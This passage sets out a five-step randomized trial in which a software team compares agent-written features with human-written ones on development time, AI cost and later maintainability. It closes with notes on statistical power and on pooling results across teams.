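1. List the next 20 features that should each take between half a day and three days. Write the acceptance tests, forecast the time for each feature, and sort them into ten pairs with similar forecasts.
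2. Toss a coin for each pair. An agent writes one feature and its author reviews it, while the author of the other writes it with completion and chat. Nobody may swap features after the toss.
3. Record the hours and the AI bill until the reviewer accepts the code, then save a copy.
4. Three months later, have someone plant one fault in each copy and choose one real request that changes the same code. Give one of these tasks to the author and the other to a colleague, at random, with the team's normal tools and a time limit.
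5. Run all the old tests afterwards, and count unfinished tasks as unfinished.

With the same illustrative inputs, 20 features and two tasks each would reliably detect only about a twofold difference. The team could learn that its agent-written code is a serious problem, but it couldn't rule out a 15% or even a 50% increase. It should read the slowest cases closely, because the reasons they were slow may be more useful than the average.

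Small trials are more informative if teams follow the same protocol and publish their results whatever they find. About 24 teams of this size would together have enough features to detect a 15% difference.
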